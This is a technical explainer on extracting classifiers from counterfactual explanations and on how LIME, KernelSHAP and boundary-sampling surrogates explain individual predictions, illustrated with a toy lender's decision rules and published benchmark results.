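*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) observes that model extraction is closely related to active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labelled. The closest match is query synthesis, where the learner can invent any input. Human experts find invented inputs awkward to label, but a classifier can label them easily.

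Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number needed. To find a single threshold with an error of at most ε, a learner needs roughly 1/ε random labelled examples. For an error of 0.001, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, while bisection needs ten queries. For a linear model with d features, the number grows as d/ε with random examples and as d log(1/ε) with chosen ones, ignoring smaller factors and given some assumptions about the data.

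The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues uses only part of this advantage. It chooses which leaf to sample but draws inputs at random within that leaf, so its thresholds are only as precise as the gaps between the samples. Extracting a 31-node tree with n = 1,000 also takes tens of thousands of queries. With a different kind of query, an algorithm can find much more precise thresholds using far fewer queries.

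### Rebuilding a tree exactly

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, assume that a service answers each query with the nearest counterfactual, the closest input that receives a different label. Their Tree Reconstruction Attack works on any classifier whose boundary consists of pieces parallel to the axes, including decision trees and random forests. It queries the centre of a box of inputs and asks for the nearest counterfactual inside that box. If there is one, the attack splits the box at the feature values where the label changes and examines the parts. If there is none, the whole box has one label and the attack doesn't split it further.

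On the first lender's rule, the attack examines five boxes:

1. **The whole square.** The lender approves the centre, (5, 5). The nearest refusal is at income 4, one unit away, so the attack splits the square there.
2. **Incomes below 4.** The lender refuses the centre, (2, 5), and the box contains no approvals. Its label is "refuse".
3. **Incomes of 4 or more.** The lender approves the centre, (7, 5). The nearest refusal in this box is at savings 3, two units away, so the attack splits the box there.
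4. **Incomes of 4 or more, savings below 3.** The lender refuses the centre, (7, 1.5), and the box contains no approvals. Its label is "refuse".
5. **Incomes of 4 or more, savings of 3 or more.** The lender approves the centre, (7, 6.5), and the box contains no refusals. Its label is "approve".

The copy gives every possible applicant the same label as the lender does, and its thresholds are as precise as the service's answers. But it does not reproduce the scores behind the labels, so the versions of the lender's software with k = 0.1 and k = 10 would yield the same tree.

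The attack depends heavily on these answers. If the service reports that a box contains no counterfactual, then no part of the box has the other label, not even a tiny region that random sampling could easily miss. Khouna and colleagues obtained the answers from OCEAN, a program that has full access to the trees and solves an optimisation problem. The attacker needs only black-box access, but the service must be able to find exact nearest counterfactuals, which is computationally hard for neural networks.

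### Why the cost can grow exponentially

Suppose the lender gives three answers instead of two. It refuses anyone with savings below 3, refers the remaining applicants to a manager if their income is below 4, and approves the rest. The attack again finds the income threshold first, because it is closer to the centre. But savings now matter on both sides of that threshold, so the attack has to find the savings threshold twice and examines seven boxes. It would have examined only five boxes if it had split on savings first.

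Khouna and colleagues prove that this can happen to any method that keeps dividing the space at the counterfactuals it finds, whichever points it queries. For a tree with n distinct thresholds, they put the minimum at 2n + 1 queries, even for someone who knows the tree and only needs to confirm it. If feature i has s_i thresholds, together they cut the space into a grid of (s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)…(s_m + 1) cells. In the worst case the attack isolates every cell, which takes

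2(s_1 + 1)(s_2 + 1)…(s_m + 1) − 1

queries. With one threshold on each of 10 features, the minimum is 21 and the worst case is 2,047. With 20 features, the minimum is 41 and the worst case is about 2.1 million.

A feature that the model never uses multiplies the number of cells by 1, so the number to check depends on how many features the tree uses rather than how many the dataset has. For some classifiers, no method can avoid checking every cell. If the labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, for example, each cell is a separate region.

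In practice the attack can need far fewer queries than in the worst case. Khouna and colleagues made exact copies of random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset of court records with five features after processing. Copying a forest of 5 trees with about 490 nodes took an average of 74 queries, and copying one of 50 trees with about 9,150 nodes took 148. Across forests of different sizes, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, because large forests contain many redundant splits.

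Five features is a favourable case. Khouna and colleagues also attacked single trees trained on datasets with about 40 features, and compared their attack with an older exact method that needs the service to reveal which leaf each input reaches. The new attack usually needed far fewer queries, but its advantage shrank for large trees on those datasets.

The attack examined about 148 boxes for the 50-tree forest, and at least half were final, so a single tree with 74 to 147 leaves gives exactly the same labels as 50 trees with over 9,000 nodes. This tree is still too large to take in at once, but a person can follow any one path through it to explain a label.

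### Linear models from one answer

A single counterfactual can be enough to copy a linear model. Applicant A, at (9, 3.5), asks the second lender, whose rule is linear, for the nearest point at which the decision would change. The lender answers (8.2, 1.9). The change is −0.8 in income and −1.6 in savings, so savings count twice as much as income. The threshold is 8.2 + 2 × 1.9 = 12. A now knows the whole policy, which is that income plus twice savings must be at least 12.

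*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any number of features, provided the distance measure is smooth (differentiable everywhere except at zero). If a ball grows around A until it touches the boundary, the boundary is tangent to the ball at the point of contact. A round ball has only one tangent line at that point, so the point determines the boundary.

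If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes in each feature, the ball is a diamond. It touches the boundary at a corner, where many lines could meet it. The nearest counterfactual for A is then (9, 1.5), which changes only savings. A learns that a unit of savings counts for at least as much as a unit of income, but not how much more. For such distances, Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactual queries are enough for p features, as long as the first query is not on the boundary. Fewer may be enough. If someone with an income of 4 and savings of 3.5 also asks, and learns that savings of 4 would be enough, the two answers determine the line.

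Some services return robust counterfactuals, which keep their new label even after small further changes. These lie beyond the boundary, so the attacker also needs the label of each starting point to know which side the boundary is on. An attacker who knows the safety margin needs one extra label query if the distance is smooth and p + 1 otherwise. All these results assume exact counterfactuals and continuous features that can take any value, so they don't cover categorical features, fixed attributes such as age, or approximate counterfactuals.

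### Copying neural networks with counterfactuals

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to use counterfactuals in an extraction attack. They collected a label and a counterfactual for each of some inputs and trained a new neural network on both. With 250 queries, the copies reached fidelities of about 90 percent or more on three datasets about income, reoffending and credit default. With 1,000 queries, they reached about 94, 93 and 98 percent. On the income data, a copy trained on labels alone reached only 81 percent with 8,059 queries.

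The attacker gained a significant advantage from knowing the data but not from knowing the original network's architecture. When the attacker drew inputs uniformly instead of from realistic data, fidelity on the income task after 1,000 queries fell to about 85 percent.

Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, found a weakness in this method. Suppose an applicant to the first lender has an income of 9 and savings of 7. The nearest counterfactual has savings just below 3. A model trained on these two points tends to put its threshold midway between them, at about 5, although the lender's is at 3. Wang and colleagues therefore also request the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which has savings of about 3 again but the original label. Training on the two points close to the boundary puts the threshold at about 3. In their tests, this produced higher fidelity with few queries, and the difference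 between methods shrank as the number of queries grew. They also prove that one such pair is enough to copy a linear model exactly.

Khouna and colleagues found that extraction attacks which train a new model often did better with approximate counterfactuals than with exact nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. An exact counterfactual also implies that no input closer to the original has a different label, but ordinary training doesn't use this information.

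### Explaining a model and keeping it secret

Answers that explain a classifier also help people copy it. Khouna and colleagues note that regulations such as the EU AI Act require more transparency, while companies that sell access to models want to protect them. If the second lender gives one applicant an exact nearest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance, it reveals its entire decision rule.

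Providers can make extraction harder by changing what they disclose. Suppose an applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1 asks the second lender what would lead to approval. If the lender measures the change by straight-line distance, the answer is to raise income by 1.8 and savings by 3.6. If it uses the sum of changes, the answer is to raise savings alone by 4.5, which is simpler advice and reveals less about the weights. This only delays extraction, because 21 well-chosen queries are enough for a model with 20 features.

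Other defences also have drawbacks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated in 2019 that copying most linear models through Amazon's service would cost $0.09 in queries, and $3.65 if the service randomly changed some of its answers. They suggest that stronger protection may require losing accuracy. For an explanation service, this would mean giving false information to honest applicants as well as to attackers. Aïvodji and colleagues add that monitoring for suspicious queries is unlikely to stop their attack, because the attacker needs few queries, chooses them in advance and can spread them over several accounts. Hidden watermarks can help a company prove theft, but only if the thief makes the copy public.

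How much a classifier's secrecy matters depends on its use. Someone with a copy of a fraud detector can use it to find transactions the detector would miss, without alerting its owner. In lending, a copy would let applicants and regulators check the policy, and the lender's main loss would be commercial, which a lender that publishes a transparent model has already accepted.

### When the copy and the classifier disagree

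Rudin objects that a reader cannot tell where an imperfect copy is wrong. Average fidelity can also hide how much the disagreements matter. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) compares two trees that copied the cart-pole controller. The first matched the controller's choices in 86.8 percent of test states and the second in 83.8 percent. When each tree had to keep the pole upright itself, the first earned a reward of 190.0, close to the controller's 200, and the second earned only 35.6.

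One reply is to use the copy to find patterns and then check them on the classifier. Bastani and colleagues did this for four of the five questions in the diabetes study, leaving out one that did not ask for a prediction or the effect of a change. The tree gave the same answer as the forest to all four, and the rule list did so for three. The researchers also extracted trees from forests that predicted students' grades, used the trees to find groups for whom gender made a large difference, and then measured that difference in the forests' predictions. In the two cases with the strongest effects, groups containing 39 and 36 percent of students accounted for about two-thirds of the total effect of gender. Because the effect is measured on the forest, an error in the tree could make this method miss a group but not create an effect that the forest lacks.

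Even a very rough copy can reveal some of a classifier's faults. Bastani and colleagues trained forests to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included the time until recurrence as a feature. This feature appeared in all ten extracted trees, although each had only seven nodes.

TREPAN's stopping test estimates how mixed the classifier's labels are in each leaf, so someone presenting the tree could mark the leaves where its label is unreliable as a guide to the classifier's. An applicant who reaches a marked leaf would then know to ask for a different explanation. The estimate still depends on the invented inputs, which may differ from the applicants who reach that leaf.

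Exact reconstruction removes all the disagreements. It also answers much of Rudin's objection that a surrogate may use different features from the original. The earlier surrogate that checked car ownership instead of savings matched every past decision, but it would disagree with the original on an invented applicant with a high income, a car and savings of 1. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would produce such applicants, but a small number of queries might still miss a rarer difference.

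If two models give the same label to every possible input, any change to an input that alters one model's label also alters the other's. The models can still compute the label differently, as with the two trees that test income and savings in opposite orders. A programmer looking for an error in the lender's software might need to know that order, but it doesn't affect what any applicant would have to change to get a different label.

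## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple surrogate to a classifier's behaviour around a single input. It does this because copying a whole classifier can take a great many queries, and a refused applicant usually wants to know about only one decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) designed LIME to need only black-box access, so it works on any kind of classifier.

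### The objective and the algorithm

LIME describes an input x by a list x′ of interpretable features, each of which is present (1) or absent (0). For an email these might be its words, even if the classifier works on something less readable. The explanation is a simple model g of these features. LIME chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier's output, L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In the usual version g is linear, Ω forbids more than K non-zero weights, and L is a weighted squared error:

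L = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The sum runs over altered inputs z, whose interpretable features are z′. The kernel π_x gives less weight to samples at a greater distance D from x, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Convert the input into its interpretable features.
2. Switch off a random selection of those features, and repeat this N times.
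3. Turn each altered list back into a real input and query the classifier.
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original input.
5. Choose K features using the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, then fit their weights by weighted least squares.
6. Report the weights. A positive weight means that the output for the class tends to be higher when the feature is present.

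In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on held-out posts, but LIME gave large weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

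The choice of interpretable features limits what LIME can find. For instance, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of important patches will explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture.

### Tables, text and images

The documentation of the LIME Python library describes three versions, with these default settings:

| Data | A feature is present if | Distance | Kernel width | Samples |
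|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables with d columns | the value is in the same quartile as the input's | Euclidean | 0.75√d | 5,000 |
| Text | the word is in the text | cosine | 25 | 5,000 |
| Images | the patch is visible | cosine | 0.25 | 1,000 |

The text version removes every occurrence of a word at once. The image version splits the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and hides some of them, for example by making them grey. By default, the library fits the weights by ridge regression, which shrinks them towards zero, and doesn't use the lasso to choose features.

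The tabular version of LIME needs training data, or at least summary statistics, to find each feature's quartiles. It samples each feature separately, picking a quartile at random and then drawing a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the quartile's edges. The samples can therefore combine values that never occur together. They also come from the whole range of the data, so the fit is local only because the kernel gives more weight to samples near the instance being explained.

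With the default settings, the kernel does little to favor samples similar to the input. The source code in *lime tabular* takes the square root of the exponential, so a sample's weight is exp(−D²/2σ²), where D² is the number of features that fall in a different quartile from the input's. With d features, the default σ² is 0.5625d. A sample that differs on all d features therefore has a weight of exp(−d/(2 × 0.5625d)), or about 0.41 for any d, compared with 1 for a sample that matches the input on every feature.

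The default also depends on the software. According to *LIME and Neighborhood*, a chapter of an online textbook, the R version uses √d, so people using the default settings in different versions can get different explanations of the same prediction.

### One applicant, three sampling regions

For the first lender's rule, the effect of the sampling region can be calculated separately from LIME's other steps. Suppose the surrogate uses income and savings directly, without quartiles, kernel weights or ridge regression. It is then the ordinary least squares linear fit to the lender's labels, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If income and savings are uncorrelated in the samples, each feature's weight is the feature's covariance with the label divided by the feature's variance.

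Over the whole square, each feature has a variance of 10²/12, or 8.33. The lender approves 42 percent of applicants. The average income is 5 overall and 7 among those approved, so the covariance between income and approval is 0.42 × (7 − 5) = 0.84, and the weight on income is 0.84/8.33, or about 0.10. Average savings are 5 overall and 6.5 among those approved, so the weight on savings is 0.42 × 1.5/8.33, or about 0.08.

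**A disc of radius 1 around A.** Incomes here run from 8 to 10, always enough for approval, so the weight on income is 0. Let v be savings minus A's 3.5. The lender approves when v is at least −0.5. The average of v is 0 and its variance is 1/4, so the covariance is the average of v times the label:

(1/π) ∫ 2v√(1 − v²) dv, from −0.5 to 1, = (2/3π) × 0.75^(3/2) ≈ 0.138.

Dividing by 1/4 gives a weight on savings of about 0.55.

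When the samples come from a disc of radius 0.4 around A, the lender approves all of them because the boundary is 0.5 away. The label never varies, so both weights are 0.

The applicant, the classifier and the fitting method are the same in all three cases. Over the whole square, income appears slightly more important than savings. In the larger disc only savings matter, and in the smaller disc neither feature matters. The result for the whole square is a fair summary of the lender's policy but describes A's position poorly, because A is close to refusal on savings and far from it on income.

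The size of the weight also depends on the radius. The weight on savings is 0.24 at radius 0.6 and rises to its maximum of 0.55 at radius 1, which is twice A's distance from the boundary. A reader who saw only "savings: 0.55" could not tell how far A's savings would have to fall to reach the boundary.

### Scores rather than labels

LIME normally fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's predicted probabilities, although papers often describe it as a linear approximation of the local decision boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues allow LIME to explain either a probability or a 0/1 indicator, but the library expects probabilities, and its tabular code stops with an error if a classifier returns only labels. The surrogate implies a boundary only where its value equals the decision threshold. Laugel and colleagues use this definition, with a threshold of 0.5, when they plot LIME's boundaries.

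The lender's software has two versions, one with a gently sloping score (k = 0.1) and one with a steep score (k = 10). In the disc of radius 0.4, fitting to the labels gives savings a weight of 0 in both versions, while fitting to the scores gives it a weight of 0.025 in the gentle version and 0.19 in the steep one.

Fitting the surrogate to scores can therefore show that savings matter even when no sample crosses the boundary. But the weights differ by a factor of seven between two classifiers with the same boundary, and the surrogates also imply different boundaries. For the gentle classifier, the surrogate reaches 0.5 at savings of 3.0, which is correct. For the steep one, it reaches 0.5 at about 1.0 because most of the samples are on the flat part of the surface, as they were for DeepFool.

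The two readings agree closely if the samples fall on both sides of the boundary and most scores are near 0 or 1. In the disc of radius 1, the weight of savings is 0.53 when the surrogate is fitted to the steep version's scores and 0.55 when it is fitted to the labels. The readings also agree on the relative weights of features when the score depends only on a weighted sum of them, as in logistic regression, because the slope of the score is then perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. This agreement requires samples that spread equally in all directions and fall on both sides of the boundary. For the surrogate to put the boundary in the right place as well, the score must be nearly linear between the samples and the threshold.

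Laugel and colleagues tested default LIME on a random forest that separates two interlocking crescents of points. For three inputs in different parts of the plot, LIME's explanations implied boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's nearest boundaries ran in different directions. Features that matter across the whole dataset had hidden those that matter locally. Reducing the kernel width helped only partly, so they proposed drawing the samples around the boundary instead.

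### What the tabular weights mean

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of tabular LIME for a linear score. With enough samples, each feature's weight settles near a multiple of the score's slope along that feature, so a feature the model ignores gets a weight of about 0. The multiple differs between features. For the score 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that have no effect, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. When the kernel width changed from 1 to 0.53, the weight for x₂ became about 0.

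Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then extended the theory to the default implementation and to nonlinear models. (They give the default width as √(0.75d), slightly larger than the value in the code.) If there are p bins per feature and the kernel is very wide, the weight on feature j approaches

p/(p − 1) × (E[f given that feature j is in the input's bin] − E[f]).

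A feature's weight compares the average output when the feature stays in the input's bin with the average over all samples, and does not measure the effect of a small change in the feature.

This gives a misleading result for A. Suppose that past applicants cover the square evenly, so the quartiles meet at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and that the software returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The approval rate is about 42 percent over all samples, 72 percent when income is in A's top quartile and 52 percent when savings are in A's second quartile. The weights are therefore 4/3 × 0.30 = 0.40 for "income above 7.5" and 4/3 × 0.10 = 0.13 for "savings between 2.5 and 5". The default kernel width changes them only slightly, to 0.41 and 0.14. LIME gives income about three times the weight of savings, although A could lose 5 of income without being refused, but little more than 0.5 of savings.

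Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. An applicant with an income of 9 and savings of 2.6 is in the same bins as A, so LIME gives both the same weights, even though the lender refuses this applicant and approves A. Two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations if they are on opposite sides of a bin edge.

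Binning can also give a feature zero weight even when it affects the score. For a linear score, a feature's weight is its coefficient times the gap between its average value in the input's bin and its average across the other bins. For example, the second lender's score is income plus twice savings. If an applicant has savings of 5 and there are five equal bins, 5 falls in the middle bin, the gap is 0, and savings get no weight even though they count double in the score. In an experiment with ten features, changing from four bins to five reduced every weight to nearly zero.

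The kernel width can even change the sign of a weight. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for a model trained on wine data, a feature that seemed to raise the prediction at one width seemed to lower it at another. They recommend a wide kernel to avoid this, but that also makes the explanation less local.

Similar results exist for the text and image versions of LIME. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas for the weights and finds that the weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, for smooth models, a superpixel's weight resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. An integrated gradient adds up the slope of the score along a path from a reference image to the image being explained, so this result also concerns the score surface rather than the boundary.

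### Why repeated runs disagree

LIME's samples are random, so running it twice on the same input can give different explanations. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) compared two runs on one image with 16,384 samples each. The similarity of the explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to very small sample weights. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels and D² is the number hidden. With a kernel width of 0.25, a sample with one hidden superpixel has a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one in ten million. A sample with half of them hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Most random samples hide about half, and only about 1 in 50,000 hides one or none. The samples therefore have little effect on the fit, so the ridge penalty dominates and pulls the coefficients towards zero, and the few samples that still count vary from run to run.

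Whether tiny weights explain LIME's instability on images depends on the distance measure. The LIME library uses cosine distance for images by default, and by that measure a half-hidden image is only 0.29 from the original. With the same kernel formula as the tabular version, that image gets a weight of about 0.5. Tiny weights therefore explain the instability in implementations that measure distance by counting hidden superpixels, but not in the library's default version.

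GLIME-Binomial, one of the remedies Tan and colleagues propose, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and counts all samples equally. They prove that it approaches the same explanation as LIME but needs far fewer samples. But at a width of σ = 0.25, with 20 superpixels, only about one sample in 440,000 would hide any superpixel. In a typical run every sample would be the original image, and the ridge fit would give all the superpixels equal weight. This result would be stable but uninformative, so the method needs a larger width to be useful.

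A second remedy changes where the samples lie. Replacing superpixels with a reference colour produces images far from the original. In tests on ImageNet, the distance was about 0.7 times the length of the original image as a vector of pixel values. The explanation also depends on whether the reference is black, blurred or an average colour. GLIME can instead add small random noise to the image, which needs no reference. As the noise shrinks, the weights approach the gradient of the score at the input.

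### Nonlinear surrogates

A linear surrogate fits badly where the score surface bends sharply. Shi, Du and Fan (2020), in *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity*, replaced it with support vector regression, which can fit curves, and also kept related words together when sampling. On 1,000 Chinese reviews, their surrogate had a higher R² (the share of the variation in the classifier's output that a surrogate reproduces) than LIME's in 98.4 percent of cases.

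*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with straight pieces joined at bends and draws the samples from a ball around the input. Across five datasets, three classifiers and six kernel widths, the average error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the error by 47 percent, so much of the improvement comes from sampling closer to the input. Adding the bends reduced LEMON's error by a further 32 percent on average, though not in every test. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at LIME's default width, the error was 0.287 with bends, 0.228 for LEMON and 0.985 for LIME. Because the outputs are probabilities, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5, so LIME's surrogate was probably extrapolating well beyond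 the samples that determined its fit.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a decision tree with softened splits. They start with an ordinary tree and adjust it by gradient descent to match the model being explained, here a neural network. The table compares the softened tree with a linear surrogate on four of their eight datasets. Stability here is the average similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means they all point in the same direction.

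| Dataset | R², linear | R², soft tree | Stability, linear | Stability, soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.785 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The soft tree had the higher R² on seven of the eight datasets, and Ames Housing was the exception. On California Housing, an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890, so softening the splits added much less than replacing the linear surrogate did. (The two housing datasets involve predicting prices, so they have no decision boundary.)

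Stability fell most on Digits, by 0.16. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that more variation between runs could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That may help a researcher who can run the method many times and compare the results, but an applicant who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether it is a good one. A more flexible surrogate is also harder to read, and one complex enough to match any classifier would itself need explaining.

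### KernelSHAP and occlusion

KernelSHAP also switches features on and off and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. It differs from LIME mainly in the weights it gives the samples. If k of the d features keep the input's values, Tan and colleagues give the weight as

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. There is no ridge penalty and, as Garreau and von Luxburg note, no binning. These weights make the fit recover Shapley values, an idea from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when it joins the others, over every order in which they could join. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features keep their values, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly in those two cases. The features' values then add up to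 the difference between the input's score and the reference score.

Occlusion is simpler. It replaces one part of the input at a time, such as a patch of an image, and records how much the score changes.

Occlusion and Shapley values can both be computed without crossing a decision boundary. Suppose the reference applicant has an income of 10 and savings of 10, and the lender uses the gentle score. A's score is 0.512. Replacing A's income with 10 leaves the score at 0.512, replacing A's savings with 10 raises it to 0.622, and replacing both raises it to 0.646. Occlusion therefore attributes 0 to A's income and −0.11 to A's savings. The Shapley values are about −0.01 and −0.12, which sum to the difference of −0.13 between A's score and the reference applicant's. The lender approves all four applicants, so the values describe differences in score among applicants who get the same decision.

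If the lender gave only labels, all four outputs would be 1 and both methods would attribute 0 to each feature, as the linear fit did in the disc of radius 0.4. But if the reference applicant also had no income and no savings, the lender would approve A and refuse the other three combinations, so each feature would have a Shapley value of 0.5. Occlusion would attribute 1 to each feature, because replacing either one would turn A's approval into a refusal.

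## Sampling near the boundary instead of around the input

If LIME samples only a small region around the input, the samples may all get the same label. For example, the lender approved everyone in the disc of radius 0.4 around A, so a linear fit to the labels gave both features a weight of 0. A wider region brings in refusals, but it can also include distant parts of the boundary that run in other directions. Laugel and colleagues argue that a surrogate meant to show what separates two classes needs samples of both, and that sampling around the input does not guarantee this. So they find the boundary first and sample there.

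### Local Surrogate

Their algorithm, Local Surrogate, needs only the classifier's labels:

1. Use Growing Spheres to find a close input with a different label.
2. Draw N points uniformly from a ball centred on that input.
3. Query the label of each point.
4. Fit a linear surrogate to the labels.

For A, the search ends at about (9, 3). The lender approves half of the points in a disc of radius 1 around that point, and a least squares fit gives income a weight of 0 and savings a weight of 0.85. The surrogate reaches 0.5 at savings of 3, which is the correct boundary. A fit to a disc of the same size around A puts the boundary at 2.95, so the choice of centre makes little difference when the input is this close. It matters more in smaller discs. With a radius of 0.4, the disc around A contains no refusals, while a fit around (9, 3) still gives income no weight and puts the boundary at 3. However,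 the weight on savings rises to 2.1, so it still depends on the radius.

Laugel and colleagues tested the method on random forests trained on the half-moons data (two interlocking crescents) and on four datasets from the public UCI repository. They measured fidelity by AUROC in a small ball around each input; an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The middle column shows LIME with a narrower kernel, whose width they optimised for each dataset.

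| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A narrower kernel was almost enough on the half-moons data but helped little on the UCI data. The test balls were centred on the inputs, which should, if anything, favour LIME. But AUROC is undefined unless a ball contains both labels, so the results are weak evidence about inputs far from the boundary. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem.

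Yousefzadeh and O'Leary calculate the closest boundary point without a surrogate and report the changes needed to reach it. If the boundary is smooth, distance is measured in a straight line, and the point is exact, then the path to it is perpendicular to the boundary and a linear fit adds little. The fit is more useful when the search is inexact. For example, bisection from A ended at (7.7, 3), which suggests lowering income by 1.3 and savings by 0.5. A linear fit to samples around that point would still give income a weight of 0, because the boundary there is the same horizontal line.

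### Finding the boundary with more features

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues object in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) that a sphere can't be sampled densely beyond a few dimensions. They are right, but fitting a plane doesn't require dense samples. Finding a nearby boundary point is harder, because Growing Spheres overshoots badly when there are many features.

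The DBA method searches only in directions where the data lie. It takes the training examples with the other label that are nearest to the input, bisects between the input and each one to find a boundary point, and keeps the boundary point closest to the input. It then samples on both sides of that point and fits a logistic regression. The number of searches does not grow with the number of features, but the method needs training data and can use many queries. One experiment used 1,000 training examples for each input, which comes to 10,000 queries at ten per bisection.

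*US-LIME* (Saadatfar and Kiani Zadegan, 2024) generates samples close to both the decision boundary and the input, and fits a linear model to them. It uses the classifier's scores to judge how close a sample is to the boundary, treating a sample as close when the classifier is uncertain about it. In the paper's tests, US-LIME had higher fidelity than LIME and three of its variants, and ran faster than the variants.

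### ABLE

ABLE (Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation), which the data-mining conference KDD accepted for 2026, borrows its search from research on adversarial examples. Khadka and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add random noise to each, moving it by at most r.
2. Push each copy across the boundary with an adversarial attack, then push the result back with a second attack. The two end points form a pair on opposite sides of the boundary.
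3. Fit a logistic regression to the labels of all the pairs.

One copy of A might be at (9.1, 3.6). The first attack lowers its savings to 2.99, where the lender refuses, and the second raises them to 3.01, where the lender approves. Many such pairs give the regression samples close to savings 3 on both sides. If there are more than two classes, the second attack targets the original class so that the pair does not straddle a different boundary.

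Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six UCI datasets. For each dataset, they used a plain neural network and two networks designed for tabular data, TabNet and TabTransformer. They explained 100 test inputs per dataset and repeated everything with ten random seeds. After trying 20 settings, they chose r = 0.2 and n = 150. They measured fidelity as the R² between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's. They measured stability as the overlap between the five most important features before and after a small change to the input, where 1 means the same five.

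| Method | Average R² | Average stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE, PGD attack | 0.906 | 0.915 | 1.4–3.8 |
| ABLE, DeepFool variant | 0.898 | 0.928 | 0.4–1.4 |
| ABLE, FGSM attack | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.1–0.5 |
| ABLE, HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 | 2.1–4.1 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 | 52–65 |
| US-LIME | 0.516 | 0.880 | 0.1–0.4 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 | 0.1–0.2 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 | 0.2 |

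FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD takes many smaller ones. CALIME is a version of LIME whose samples follow estimated causal relationships between features.

ABLE had the highest fidelity for 16 of the 18 networks, sometimes by a wide margin. For the plain network trained on forest cover data, ABLE with PGD scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. But for TabNet trained on income data, LIME scored 0.946 and ABLE's best result was 0.874.

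### How strong the evidence for ABLE is

The figure of 16 out of 18 uses the best of the four ABLE variants on each network. Picking the best variant makes little difference for someone with access to gradients, since PGD alone beat all four competitors on 15 networks. HopSkipJump, the only variant that doesn't need gradients and so works with black-box access, beat all four on 12.

The advantage in stability is smaller. Khadka and colleagues count ABLE as best in 12 of 18 cases, but this count includes four ties and again uses the best of four variants. GLIME was slightly more stable on average than the HopSkipJump variant. The stability measure is also too lenient for the car evaluation data, which have only six features. Any two sets of five features share at least four, so the score cannot fall below 0.67.

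A more serious problem is that Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's test points were within 0.2 of the input, while LIME's came from a much wider region, where a linear model is usually harder to fit. The comparison does not include a linear model fitted directly to the copies within 0.2 of the input, so the results cannot separate the benefit of sampling at the boundary from the benefit of testing on a small region.

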